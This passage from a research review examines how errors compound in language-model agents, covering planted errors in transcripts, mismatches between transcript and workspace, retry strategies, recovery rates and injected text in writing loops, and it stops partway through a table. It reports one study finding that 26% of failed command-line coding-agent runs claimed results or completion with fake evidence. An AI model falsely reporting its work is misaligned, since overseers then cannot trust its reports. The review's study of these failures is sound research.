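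A further experiment provides better evidence. The researchers ran the same number of round trips but repeated a single pair of instructions throughout. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it cycled through different pairs on the same documents. The model reread its own output equally often in both cases, so rereading alone can't explain most of the damage, which came from new kinds of edit. The difference could simply be the accumulated damage from each new pair. Each document has about seven pairs of instructions, and if each pair lowered the score by 6% the first time and not at all afterwards, the final score would be about 65.

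Earlier studies of prose had found both steady loss of facts and convergence towards similar texts. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) passed texts through chains of 50 model calls, with instructions to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from each text. The distribution of properties such as toxicity and length often changed between the first call and the last. Texts also moved towards similar end states, more strongly when the instructions were open-ended. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. Few facts were lost with French, but the loss was much faster with Thai. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round, a bus was fined instead, and by the hundredth, a small car was receiving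 compensation.

DELEGATE-52 provides some direct evidence that errors compound, though only in badly damaged files. GPT 5.4, acting as judge, classified 8% of the edits from round trips that scored below 20 as impossible to carry out, because earlier errors had removed something the instruction needed. Lost content also rarely came back, since a model that can repair a broken format still can't restore a payment that no remaining file contains. GPT 5.4's score drops totaled 32.7 points per run and its net loss was 28.5, so later gains recovered only about 4 points.

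The design can't show how much of the rest is compounding. Every session starts without a transcript, which rules out self-conditioning through it. Models also never receive files damaged by another source, so the results can't show whether a model's own errors are especially harmful to it. One way to find out would be to have the model make the same edit to the original file, a copy it had damaged, and a copy with similar damage from another source, then compare how much further each deteriorates.

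## Errors planted in a model's own history

DELEGATE-52 couldn't show whether a model works worse when it can see its own earlier mistakes. Counting mistakes in ordinary runs doesn't show this either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that the error rate in models' reasoning traces was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. One error may lead to the next, but the gap could also arise because some traces are harder than others. Suppose that errors never influence each other, and that 80% of the traces are easy, with a 1% chance of error at every step, while the other 20% are hard, with a 10% chance. Because most errors occur in the hard traces, the error rate would then be about 2.7% after a correct step and 7.4% after a wrong one, a ratio of 2.8, which is almost the same as the measured ratio.

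To test whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones, an experimenter has to control which errors appear in its history and keep everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues did this in September 2025 with a simple arithmetic task. They found that models tend to make more errors when their transcripts contain their own earlier errors, an effect they called self-conditioning.

### A running total

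The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers, adds them to its running total and replies with the new total. In one example, the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the correct reply is 57. The next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), so the next correct reply is 57 − 64 − 32 = −39. When Sinha and colleagues tested how many turns a model can manage, they gave it only one word per turn.

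The user supplies the plan word by word and the prompt contains the dictionary, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

The researchers used two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the new total follows correctly from the previous one, even if that one was wrong. If the model had replied 67 instead of 57 in the first turn, −29 would count as correct in the second, because 67 − 96 = −29. Without this rule, one early mistake would make every later answer count as a new error.

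Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect in the first turn. Yet the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. To fall that fast, the model must have averaged about 95.5% per turn or less, and accuracy per turn did decline as the runs went on.

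Models did lookup and addition separately with almost perfect accuracy over long runs when they had no total to maintain. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly but stayed much higher than in the full task. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of a total while looking up new numbers.

### Replacing the past answers

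A model's transcript is longer at turn 100 than at turn 1 and usually contains more mistakes. To separate the effects of these two changes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share with wrong totals, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, any fall in accuracy since turn 1 is due to length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong totals rises, the extra fall is due to the errors themselves, an effect called self-conditioning, because the number of turns stays the same.

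Both longer histories and planted errors reduced accuracy. With a clean history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, stayed nearly perfect. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers planted more errors, so greater size apparently helps with long transcripts but not with the mistakes in them.

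Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so a model that follows several correct examples with another correct answer may also follow many wrong totals with another wrong one. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their input, so this explanation gives little reason to expect them to be less affected.

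If mistakes in the transcript cause the harm, removing them should help. With Gemma3-12B, the researchers kept only the most recent turns, and the model stayed accurate for longer as they shortened this window. But a shorter window removes text as well as mistakes, so the gain combines the effects of both. This remedy also suits the task unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, while a coding agent often needs details from much earlier turns.

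Prompting the model at each turn to verify its previous total, and to add up the whole history again if necessary, worked less well. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns, but their accuracy collapsed sooner because the checks used up their context window. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

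### Models that think before answering

A thinking model is trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In these experiments, the harness deleted that reasoning before the next turn, leaving only the answer in the transcript. With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same at every error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

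Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Alternatively, deleting earlier reasoning may help the model start fresh on each turn. The traces they inspected did not refer to answers from earlier turns, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse as the planted error rate rose. They are not a clean comparison with the Qwen3 thinking models, however, because the two groups differed in both their training and what their transcripts contained. The Gemma3 models stopped reasoning when the transcript contained no earlier reasoning, so the researchers had to plant artificial reasoning along with the wrong answers.

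Stable turn accuracy also doesn't mean that the final total is right. A model is marked correct if it adds the next number correctly to a wrong planted total, but would be marked wrong if it ignored that total and worked out the true one from all the words so far. If the researchers applied this definition strictly, the thinking models must have used the latest planted total, so they avoided new mistakes but didn't correct the old ones. That is hard to reconcile with their traces, which never refer to earlier answers.

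### A single wrong value that persists

An old error can do a lot of damage even if the model makes no new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B without thinking on a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, determine whether the record had appeared before, and report a running count of the records processed. Without interference, the count was right in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

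Serval then edited one of the model's own answers from around step 100, making the counter 10 too high. Twenty steps later, all 20 runs were still counting from the wrong value. When the harness stated the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

In the uncorrected runs, every count after the planted error is wrong, but by the turn-accuracy rule each run contains only that one error, because the model adds 1 correctly at every later step. Planted mistakes can therefore persist without making new mistakes more likely. Self-conditioning refers only to an increase in new mistakes. In a coding task, a wrong belief about what a function returns could also persist for a whole run, and the agent would then produce a broken program even if it reasoned correctly from that belief.

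In another experiment, Serval left the answers unchanged and put irrelevant text before each message, an ordinary external perturbation. The table shows the results of adding something else to this text, over 200 steps and 20 runs per row.

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a wrong counter | Share of all counts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Neutral filler before each message | 19 | 43% |
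| The true count, once, after the first error | 15 | 21% |
| The true count before each message | 0 | 0% |

In this task, the model needed to see the true count often to recover from errors and stay correct. Of the 15 runs that received it once, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, while five never recovered. But Serval supplied the count from outside, and a working agent may have no equally reliable source.

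The longer runs also revealed failures that a short outside test can miss. With irrelevant text before each of 400 messages, the counter eventually failed in all 20 runs. On one of the two machines Serval used, however, half the runs were still error-free after more than 100 steps. The text caused no detectable increase in errors on the current record's code and sum. A tester who added it to a single message and checked the reply would very probably have concluded that it was harmless.

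Some late failures have little to do with earlier mistakes. Serval measured how often the model misjudged whether a record was a repeat, counting only steps with no previous error of any kind. On one machine these misjudgments rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 afterwards, and the result on the other machine was similar. There are too few errors for a firm estimate, but a longer history, or the growing number of records to remember, seems to make misjudgments more frequent even when the history contains no errors.

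### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

All these studies use planted answers, an external perturbation, to learn about self-generated input. Planting the errors allows a causal conclusion because the error rate doesn't depend on how hard the run was. But it leaves open whether a model reacts to its own mistakes as it does to someone else's.

There is some evidence that errors a model would be unlikely to make affect it differently from its own likely errors. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), models playing games had a failed move in their transcript. When the move was one the model would almost never have chosen, seeing it made the model more likely to choose it. When the move was a mistake the model was already likely to make, seeing it made the model less likely to repeat it, though still more likely than it should have been after the move failed. The experiments didn't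 include tool calls, so this may not carry over to coding agents. If it does, experiments that plant unusual errors could exaggerate the harm that a model's own errors do.

The running-total task also has no files or other environment, so the total exists only in the record of the work, and the planted answers change both. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that this design does not separate the effects of the two changes.

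### Tests on newer models

Most current coding agents run on models that can think, so it matters very much whether thinking removes self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models are from 2025, and the closest test on a 2026 model gives less reassuring results. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The user asks a question, and the transcript shows a wrong answer from the assistant. This exchange occurs five times before the user asks the same question again, and nobody tells the model that it was wrong.

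For the coding test, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems per model that the model had failed on its first attempt. They sampled its answers several times and planted its most common mistake in its history, so these errors were close to ones it would make unaided. Compared with asking the question in a fresh conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 36% on the coding problems and 37% on 43 problems about shapes. A single wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy slightly more, by 45% on the coding problems and 39% on the shape problems.

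These figures measure something slightly different from self-conditioning in the running-total task. Every turn of that task had a new answer, so a model couldn't go wrong simply by copying an old one. In this case the question never changes, and copying probably explains much of the loss. Nam and colleagues tested seven small models on difficult multiple-choice questions with five planted copies of a wrong answer. Depending on the model, 65% to 94% of the wrong answers were the planted one, compared with about 33% if the model had picked evenly among the three wrong options. The planted options were random, so models also copied mistakes they would not necessarily have made.

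The user in these tests also repeats the same question five times without comment, whereas a coding agent would normally see a failing test or an error message. The coding problems were ones that each model had already failed, so the results provide little evidence about work that the model usually does well.

The test also provides little evidence about the effect of thinking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 2,048 thinking tokens, which is not much for a hard programming problem, and the study doesn't compare the same model with thinking on and off. The study's training experiments are more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers did little to protect small models against planted mistakes. When Nam and colleagues included wrong answers in the training prompts, accuracy with planted assistant errors was 43% higher than after the ordinary training. This is some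 evidence that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make a model ignore its past errors, although models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions are very different from a commercial coding agent. Even the improved models did not reliably become better at correcting themselves over several real attempts.

Thinking may also give less protection in a long transcript. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context made two models reason for less time on mathematics problems and start fewer checks of their own work. Adding the words "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning produced with the long input improved both models' results, but they improved more when the extra context was removed. That context was not the models' own output, so this is only indirect evidence about agents. But if thinking protects a model by letting it consider each step independently,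 anything that shortens the thinking could bring back some of the effect.

A model's ability to recover from mistakes seems partly separate from its ability to get far without making them. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models on chains of tasks with checkable answers. GPT-5 completed the deepest chains and had the highest recovery rate, but some smaller models also recovered well without getting especially far. Developers therefore can't safely infer how a model will handle its own errors from how long it usually works without making any.

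None of these studies repeats the planted-history experiment on a 2026 model with unrestricted thinking. For now, self-conditioning seems well established for models that answer directly, and thinking seems to have removed it in one model family on one simple task.

### Similar failures in agents

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in less artificial tasks. They read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks: GAIA (general questions that require tools), ALFWorld (text-based simulated household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They looked for runs where the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, misjudged its progress because of its own previous output, or based its plan on a wrong explanation of a failure. They estimate that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resemble self-conditioning.

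These are shares of failures, not of all runs, and the researchers warn that judging which steps were correct is subjective. The annotations also can't show what caused the repetition. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Its earlier failed searches may have caused this loop, or it may never have had a better idea and would have done the same with a clean transcript. Restarting the agent from the same point in the shop, with and without the record of failed searches, would help distinguish these explanations.

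## Errors in the transcript and errors in the workspace

When a coding agent makes a wrong edit, the mistake usually stays in both the workspace and the transcript. If the run then goes badly, the model may be copying or trusting what it reads in the transcript, or the broken file may be making the remaining work harder. Neither DELEGATE-52 nor the running-total experiments could separate these two causes.

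Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce stopped agents in the middle of their tasks and saved each transcript along with the exact state of the workspace. They then changed one without changing the other and had a model continue from there.

### One wrong value, four transcripts

Pakhomov and colleagues' first test environment was AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. The agent queries tools to work out which item belongs in each square and then commits that item. The researchers took 319 states from two thirds of the way through such tasks, each with a wrong item already in the grid. In one, the agent had put item C1795 in a square that needed C4801, and the tool had accepted it.

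GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from every state with four different transcripts, and the grid was wrong in all four. The score is the share of the next three unfinished squares that hold the right item at the end. A square with a wrong item counts as unfinished, so the original mistake was nearly always among the three.

| Transcript | Squares right |
|---|---|
| Original, including the wrong call | 50.1% |
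| Original plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note that identifies the error and gives the correct item | 65.8% |
| Wrong call rewritten as the correct one | 43.7% |

With the rewritten call, the transcript shows the agent choosing C4801, the right answer, and the tool accepting it, while the grid still contains C1795. The models did 6.4 points worse with the rewritten call than with the original (95% interval 4.0 to 8.9), although a model that simply copied from its transcript should have done better.

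Pakhomov and colleagues included the neutral note to measure how much of the truthful note's benefit comes from adding any message at all. They matched the two notes in role, position and length, but not in apparent author. The truthful note names the research pipeline as its author and describes the correction as verified, which may have given it extra authority. It also arrives as a user message, and earlier studies found that older models notice an error more readily when it seems to be the user's than when it seems to be their own. Apparent authorship may therefore explain some of the 22-point gap between the truthful note and the rewritten call, but it can't explain the 6.4-point loss, because the agent is the apparent author of both the original and the rewritten call.

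In follow-up runs, a note giving only the correct item raised the score by 11.7 points over the original transcript, and the full note raised it by 16.5. A note that only identified the wrong item made no detectable difference. The need to supply the correct item limits the result's practical value, since a harness that already had that item could enter it directly.

The rewritten transcript also tests self-conditioning, which predicts that removing the visible mistake should help with the other squares. But 4.1 of the 6.4 points were lost on those other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this. When they also corrected the grid in a further experiment, rewriting the call made no detectable difference on average (a loss of 1.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 1.0).

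This is weaker evidence against self-conditioning than it may seem. One wrong call in a transcript of several hundred messages is a far lower error rate than those Sinha and colleagues planted. The two models also hadn't made these mistakes themselves, because the original runs came from other models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

### A database write that did or did not happen

The second environment, AppWorld, is closer to programming. The agent writes Python code that operates simulated everyday apps, and an evaluator checks the resulting database. GPT-5.5 worked on each task until it made its first successful change to the data, while the task was still unfinished. Pakhomov and colleagues then restored the database with or without that change. They also gave the next model either the original receipt, such as a confirmation that an email draft had been created, or an error message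 stating that no data had changed.

The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,040 continuations of 65 tasks.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt in the transcript | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Error message in the transcript | 45.4% | 38.5% |

When the change was missing, performance was 16.9 points lower with the success receipt than with the error message, but it was 10.4 points higher when the change was present. The two combinations in which the transcript was accurate differed by only 3.5 points, so a failed write did little harm as long as the transcript reported it.

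After a success receipt, the models sent the request again in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was present, so they didn't rely on the receipt alone, and something in the environment must often have revealed that the change was missing. In the 40 tasks where the write had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of runs after the false error message, compared with 4% after the true receipt. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%. The wording may have contributed, because only the error message includes an explicit statement about whether any data changed.

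Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, bringing the total to eight. In six of the eight, the effect of the receipt clearly depended on the database. A seventh showed this dependence only at the usual 95% level, and GPT-4o mini did not show it even at that level.

The researchers created these mismatches, so their results don't show how common they are. None occurred on their own in the AppWorld source runs, where all 72 successful writes had reached the database. In AgentCE-Bench, 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished ended with a wrong item that the tool had confirmed. Coding agents can also write the false entry themselves. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, 26% of failed runs included a claim of results or completion with fake evidence.

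### Asking again without the failed program

Failed attempts at some programming tasks do not damage the workspace. If a model writes one self-contained function and it fails, the harness can discard it, and the mistake carries over only if the harness includes it in the next prompt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested whether small models do better with or without the failed program in the prompt.

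In self-repair, the harness returns the failed program with the test output and asks for a correction. Researchers usually compare this with a single attempt. But a model whose output is partly random may succeed on a second try even without feedback, so this comparison can overstate how much the feedback helps. Verma therefore used blind resampling as a control, in which the harness sends the original prompt again with no sign of the earlier failure.

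He also added a placebo condition, in which the model sees its failed program and a notice saying only that the program was incorrect. The difference between blind resampling and the placebo gives the effect of seeing the failed program. The difference between the placebo and full feedback gives the effect of the information in the test output.

The table shows the percentage of 378 short Python exercises that three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder solved with up to eight retries.

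| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Placebo | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Test output and written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, self-repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than blind resampling while using twice as many tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 6.9 points with the placebo. At 7 billion parameters, the differences from blind resampling are not significant. The test output had no detectable advantage over the placebo at any model size.

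Although the model is blind here, the harness still runs the tests after each attempt and stops at the first program that passes. Blind resampling therefore needs an external check good enough to identify a correct answer.

To find out why seeing the failed program does harm, Verma measured how similar each attempt's text was to the previous attempt's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Seeing the failed program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Near-copies, with a similarity above 0.95, made up 33% to 68% of retries when models saw the failed program, but only 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Models that saw their program mostly made small edits to it, even when it needed a different approach.

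The tendency to copy was about equally strong at all three sizes. Verma argues that bigger models lose less because their failed programs are better starting points, and reports that the penalty correlates closely with the score on first attempts (0.96 over six configurations from two model families). Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a stronger model has fewer failed exercises on which to lose points. On the exercises that the models had to retry, the placebo lowered the scores of both DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 17 points, although their first attempts had solved 20% and 60% of the full set. The largest Qwen model lost about 6.5 points by this measure, so the improvement at that size seems real, but the smooth trend is doubtful.

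Verma attributes the harm to a model seeing its own output, because adding two solved exercises to the prompt made no difference. But those were correct programs for other exercises. Verma did not test a failed program for the same exercise by another author, which might mislead the model just as much.

Feedback can beat blind resampling when it contains information the model couldn't have inferred from the prompt. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote programs to control robots. With guidance compiled from the failure, they fixed 18.1 percentage points more of the failures within five retries than with blind resampling. Feedback from a different episode of the same task did almost as well, which suggests that the models benefited more from facts about the task than from a review of their own mistake. With a 32-billion-parameter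 model, both methods fixed the same 52 of 55 failures. On one task, guided models did 15 points worse than those using blind resampling because the guidance was to grasp a nut at its centre, when the robot needed to grasp the rim.

Pointing a model to the faulty lines doesn't seem to be enough. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) compared writing a fresh program with replacing only the code that the failing tests most strongly implicated. Local replacement did better only on budgets below 372 tokens, which are too small for even one fresh attempt.

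### Repeating a call that just failed

Agents that call tools can get stuck in a cruder way. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, describes a run by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, which had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. It did the conversion correctly and then sent this call:

`write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`

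The tool rejected it. The model sent exactly the same call five times in all, until it ran out of steps.

Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. He altered correct calls, each in a fixed way, so that they would fail. He then measured how likely a model was to write the failed call before and after that call and its error message were added to the transcript. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

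The rise could come from the presence of the call's text or from the error message. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Let c be the transcript before the call, a the failed call, n the neutral reply and e the error message. The total change in log-probability is then the sum of two parts:

log P(a | c, a, e) − log P(a | c) = [log P(a | c, a, n) − log P(a | c)] + [log P(a | c, a, e) − log P(a | c, a, n)]

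The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second is the effect of the error message reporting that it failed. If the model used the error message well, the second would be strongly negative. For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the two parts were 11.7 and 2.2, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely. Over all the models, 83% of the rise came from the text of the call. When the models had to repair Python programs, the interpreter's error messages made them slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but this effect was far smaller than the increase from having the code in the transcript.

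These planted calls may exaggerate the problem. A model that always chose its most likely next token would not have written any of them at that point, and the games experiments showed that an unlikely mistake can affect a model differently from one it was already likely to make. Gumaan therefore also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks and make its own mistakes.

| Treatment of failed calls | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
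|---|---|---|
| Call and error stay in the transcript | 31% | 42% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Short description replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| Harness blocks the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 42% |
| Harness deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step made repetition far worse. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it produced the same call again when the harness restored the earlier transcript. Verma had the same problem and set the temperature of retries to 0.8, which is why fresh starts worked in his experiment. Clearing the transcript can help only if something else makes the next attempt different.

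Less repetition didn't mean more solved tasks, either. When the harness blocked the failed `write_file` call, the model sent it again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat calls had no detectable effect on repetition but raised task success by 17 points, and Gumaan could not identify why. These results all come from one very small model.

Gumaan tested deletion because Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, had recommended clearing the context before every retry. Yang assumes that an agent succeeds with probability p₀ on its first attempt and with a lower probability p₁ once its transcript contains a failure. The chance of success within three attempts is then 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)². An agent from the company Verdent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% in three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success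 on every task, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. With Verdent's figures, Yang's equation gives a p₁ of 11.3%. If each attempt has eight steps, this implies that the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failure as before it.

That ratio is very weak evidence of contamination. Yang chose p₁ to match the three-attempt score, so the close fit he reports was guaranteed. More importantly, the tasks that remain after a failed attempt are harder on average, which lowers later success even with an empty transcript. In Yang's own data, the agent OpenHands began each attempt afresh and solved 44.1% of tasks in five tries, far below the 79.0% expected if attempts were independent. Yang attributes that gap to differences in task difficulty, which would also explain Verdent's.

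### How often agents recover

Agents also recover from many mistakes without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%, usually within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

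Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of the errors that began later in the same run. The rate was 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and 47.5% when they were of different types.

Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. A mistake in the transcript would then be useful as long as its correction was there too, which is nearly the opposite of self-conditioning. But an agent that has recovered from one kind of error has already shown that it can handle that kind on that task, so we would expect a high recovery rate the second time even without learning. In every pair of errors of the same type, the agent also repeated a kind of mistake it had already fixed.

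Agents recovered from 71.9% of their errors on average in successful runs and 37.8% in failed runs. Part of this difference follows almost by definition, because an unfixed error is often why a task fails. Partial recovery helped very little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

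None of these tasks involved programming, but *Failure as a Process* reached a similar conclusion about command-line coding agents. Successful runs contained errors too, and differed from failed ones mainly in whether the agent recovered. Once an agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis, further repairs rarely helped.

### When to clear the history

Whether to clear the transcript of a failed attempt depends on what the attempt left in the workspace. If it left nothing, or the harness can restore the files to an earlier version, the transcript contains little more than a bad example and a record of what didn't work. Deleting it should be safe, provided the next attempt can differ and there is a test for success.

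The evidence that a fresh start beats self-repair comes mainly from Verma's models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the advantage nearly vanished at 7 billion. Gumaan's models were smaller still. The best evidence for larger models comes from Nam and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models answered better in a fresh conversation than after five planted mistakes, but their test had no workspace.

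If the failed attempt edited files, sent an email or stopped halfway through a database update, the transcript may be the only record of what it did. A model that starts with an empty transcript has no particular reason to look for the damage. The experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues are most relevant here, and they used large recent models, but they tested false entries rather than missing ones. With a missing entry, the model at least has no false record that a job is finished, and a coding agent can often compare its files with the last saved version. Rolling back the files and the transcript together would remove the error from both, but it wouldn't undo a sent email.

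A harness could also keep a short factual note of the damage and drop the failed attempt, but this has not yet shown a clear advantage in realistic coding work. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compared ways of passing on a failed attempt to fix a real Python bug. On the tests that reveal the bug, agents did no better with a written lesson than with the transcript, although the study was too small to rule out some advantage. Among the retries that fixed the bug, those also given the earlier test output more often failed other tests that the correct fix passes.

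## The same loop with and without outside pressure

Running the same loop twice, once undisturbed and once with a perturbation, is the most direct way to find out what outside tests miss. The comparison also needs repeated undisturbed runs, like those of Mahmud and colleagues, to show how much the results vary by chance.

### How far undisturbed runs diverge

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured this variation with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Three models ran in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten rounds were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in each round.

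Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Rounding in the server's arithmetic depends on how it groups requests and divides the work, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The transcripts differ from then on. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

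An average score doesn't show how much results vary between attempts at the same task. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for agent work, solved 34.4% of tasks on average in R2E-Gym. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the attempts would disagree on about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2, a stronger model in a different harness, the figure was 27%.

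*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, incidentally includes control runs. Its simulated user gives feedback only after a first attempt has failed, so first attempts with and without that user run under identical conditions. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail with one coding model, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another. If someone had reworded the prompts between the two rounds, these changes could easily have looked like sensitivity to wording.

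Repeating runs reduces the problem, but small effects take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per task, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

### Text injected into a writing loop

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) compares disturbed runs with control runs. The loop contains no code. The model, gpt-4o-mini, receives a short text with an instruction to continue it, then reads its own continuation and continues again, for 30 steps. In a disturbed run, the program replaces the model's output with other text at step 15.

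A rule determines how each output becomes part of the next input. If Xₜ is the input at step t and Yₜ is the model's output, the two main rules are:

- append: Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ followed by Yₜ
- replace: Xₜ₊₁ = Yₜ

A coding agent's transcript follows the append rule, while compaction is closer to the replace rule because a summary replaces the earlier transcript. In the main experiments, Kaplanski also limited the input to its latest 12,000 characters, about 3,000 tokens.

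To compare runs, he used an embedding model to convert the last 4,000 characters of each run into a list of numbers reflecting their content. An algorithm then sorted these endings into 12 clusters of similar texts. He counted two runs as disagreeing if their endings fell in different clusters.

gpt-4o-mini had also written the injected text, at a late step of another run with a different opening. The text's resemblance to the receiving run's own output mattered, since off-topic encyclopedia-style text had no visible effect beyond chance in a pilot with the append rule, even at 400 tokens.

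The main append experiment ran each of 50 openings four times at every dose. Undisturbed runs from the same opening ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time.

| Injected tokens | Disagreed with the undisturbed run | After subtracting 34.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points |

At 400 tokens, the net effect is 67.0 − 34.7 = 32.3, the largest in the experiment. Kaplanski estimates that about 40 tokens, or two sentences, are enough to bring disagreement to 50%, but about two thirds of that disagreement would have occurred anyway. The 40-token estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the openings came from only five families of prompts.

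The chance rate is also less certain than it appears. Kaplanski counts each pair of control runs twice, once in each order, so his margin of about four points is too small.

Subtracting the baseline disagreement can also make the effect look smaller than it is. Since 34.7% of pairs disagree without an injection, the net effect can't exceed 65.3 points. Suppose an injection sends a share q of runs to a different cluster and leaves the rest to chance. Then 0.670 = q + (1 − q) × 0.347, so q is about 49%. On this simple assumption, the 400-token injection redirected about half the runs, although the net effect was only 32 points.

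### Moving a run and moving it for good

A run can change cluster at the injection and later return, so Kaplanski also counted the runs that stayed away, using two measures. The broader count includes every run that left its cluster at the injection and was outside it at the end. The stricter count includes only those that ended in the cluster they first moved to. These are the results under the append rule.

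| Memory | Injected tokens | Left at the injection | Still outside at the end | Still in the first new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
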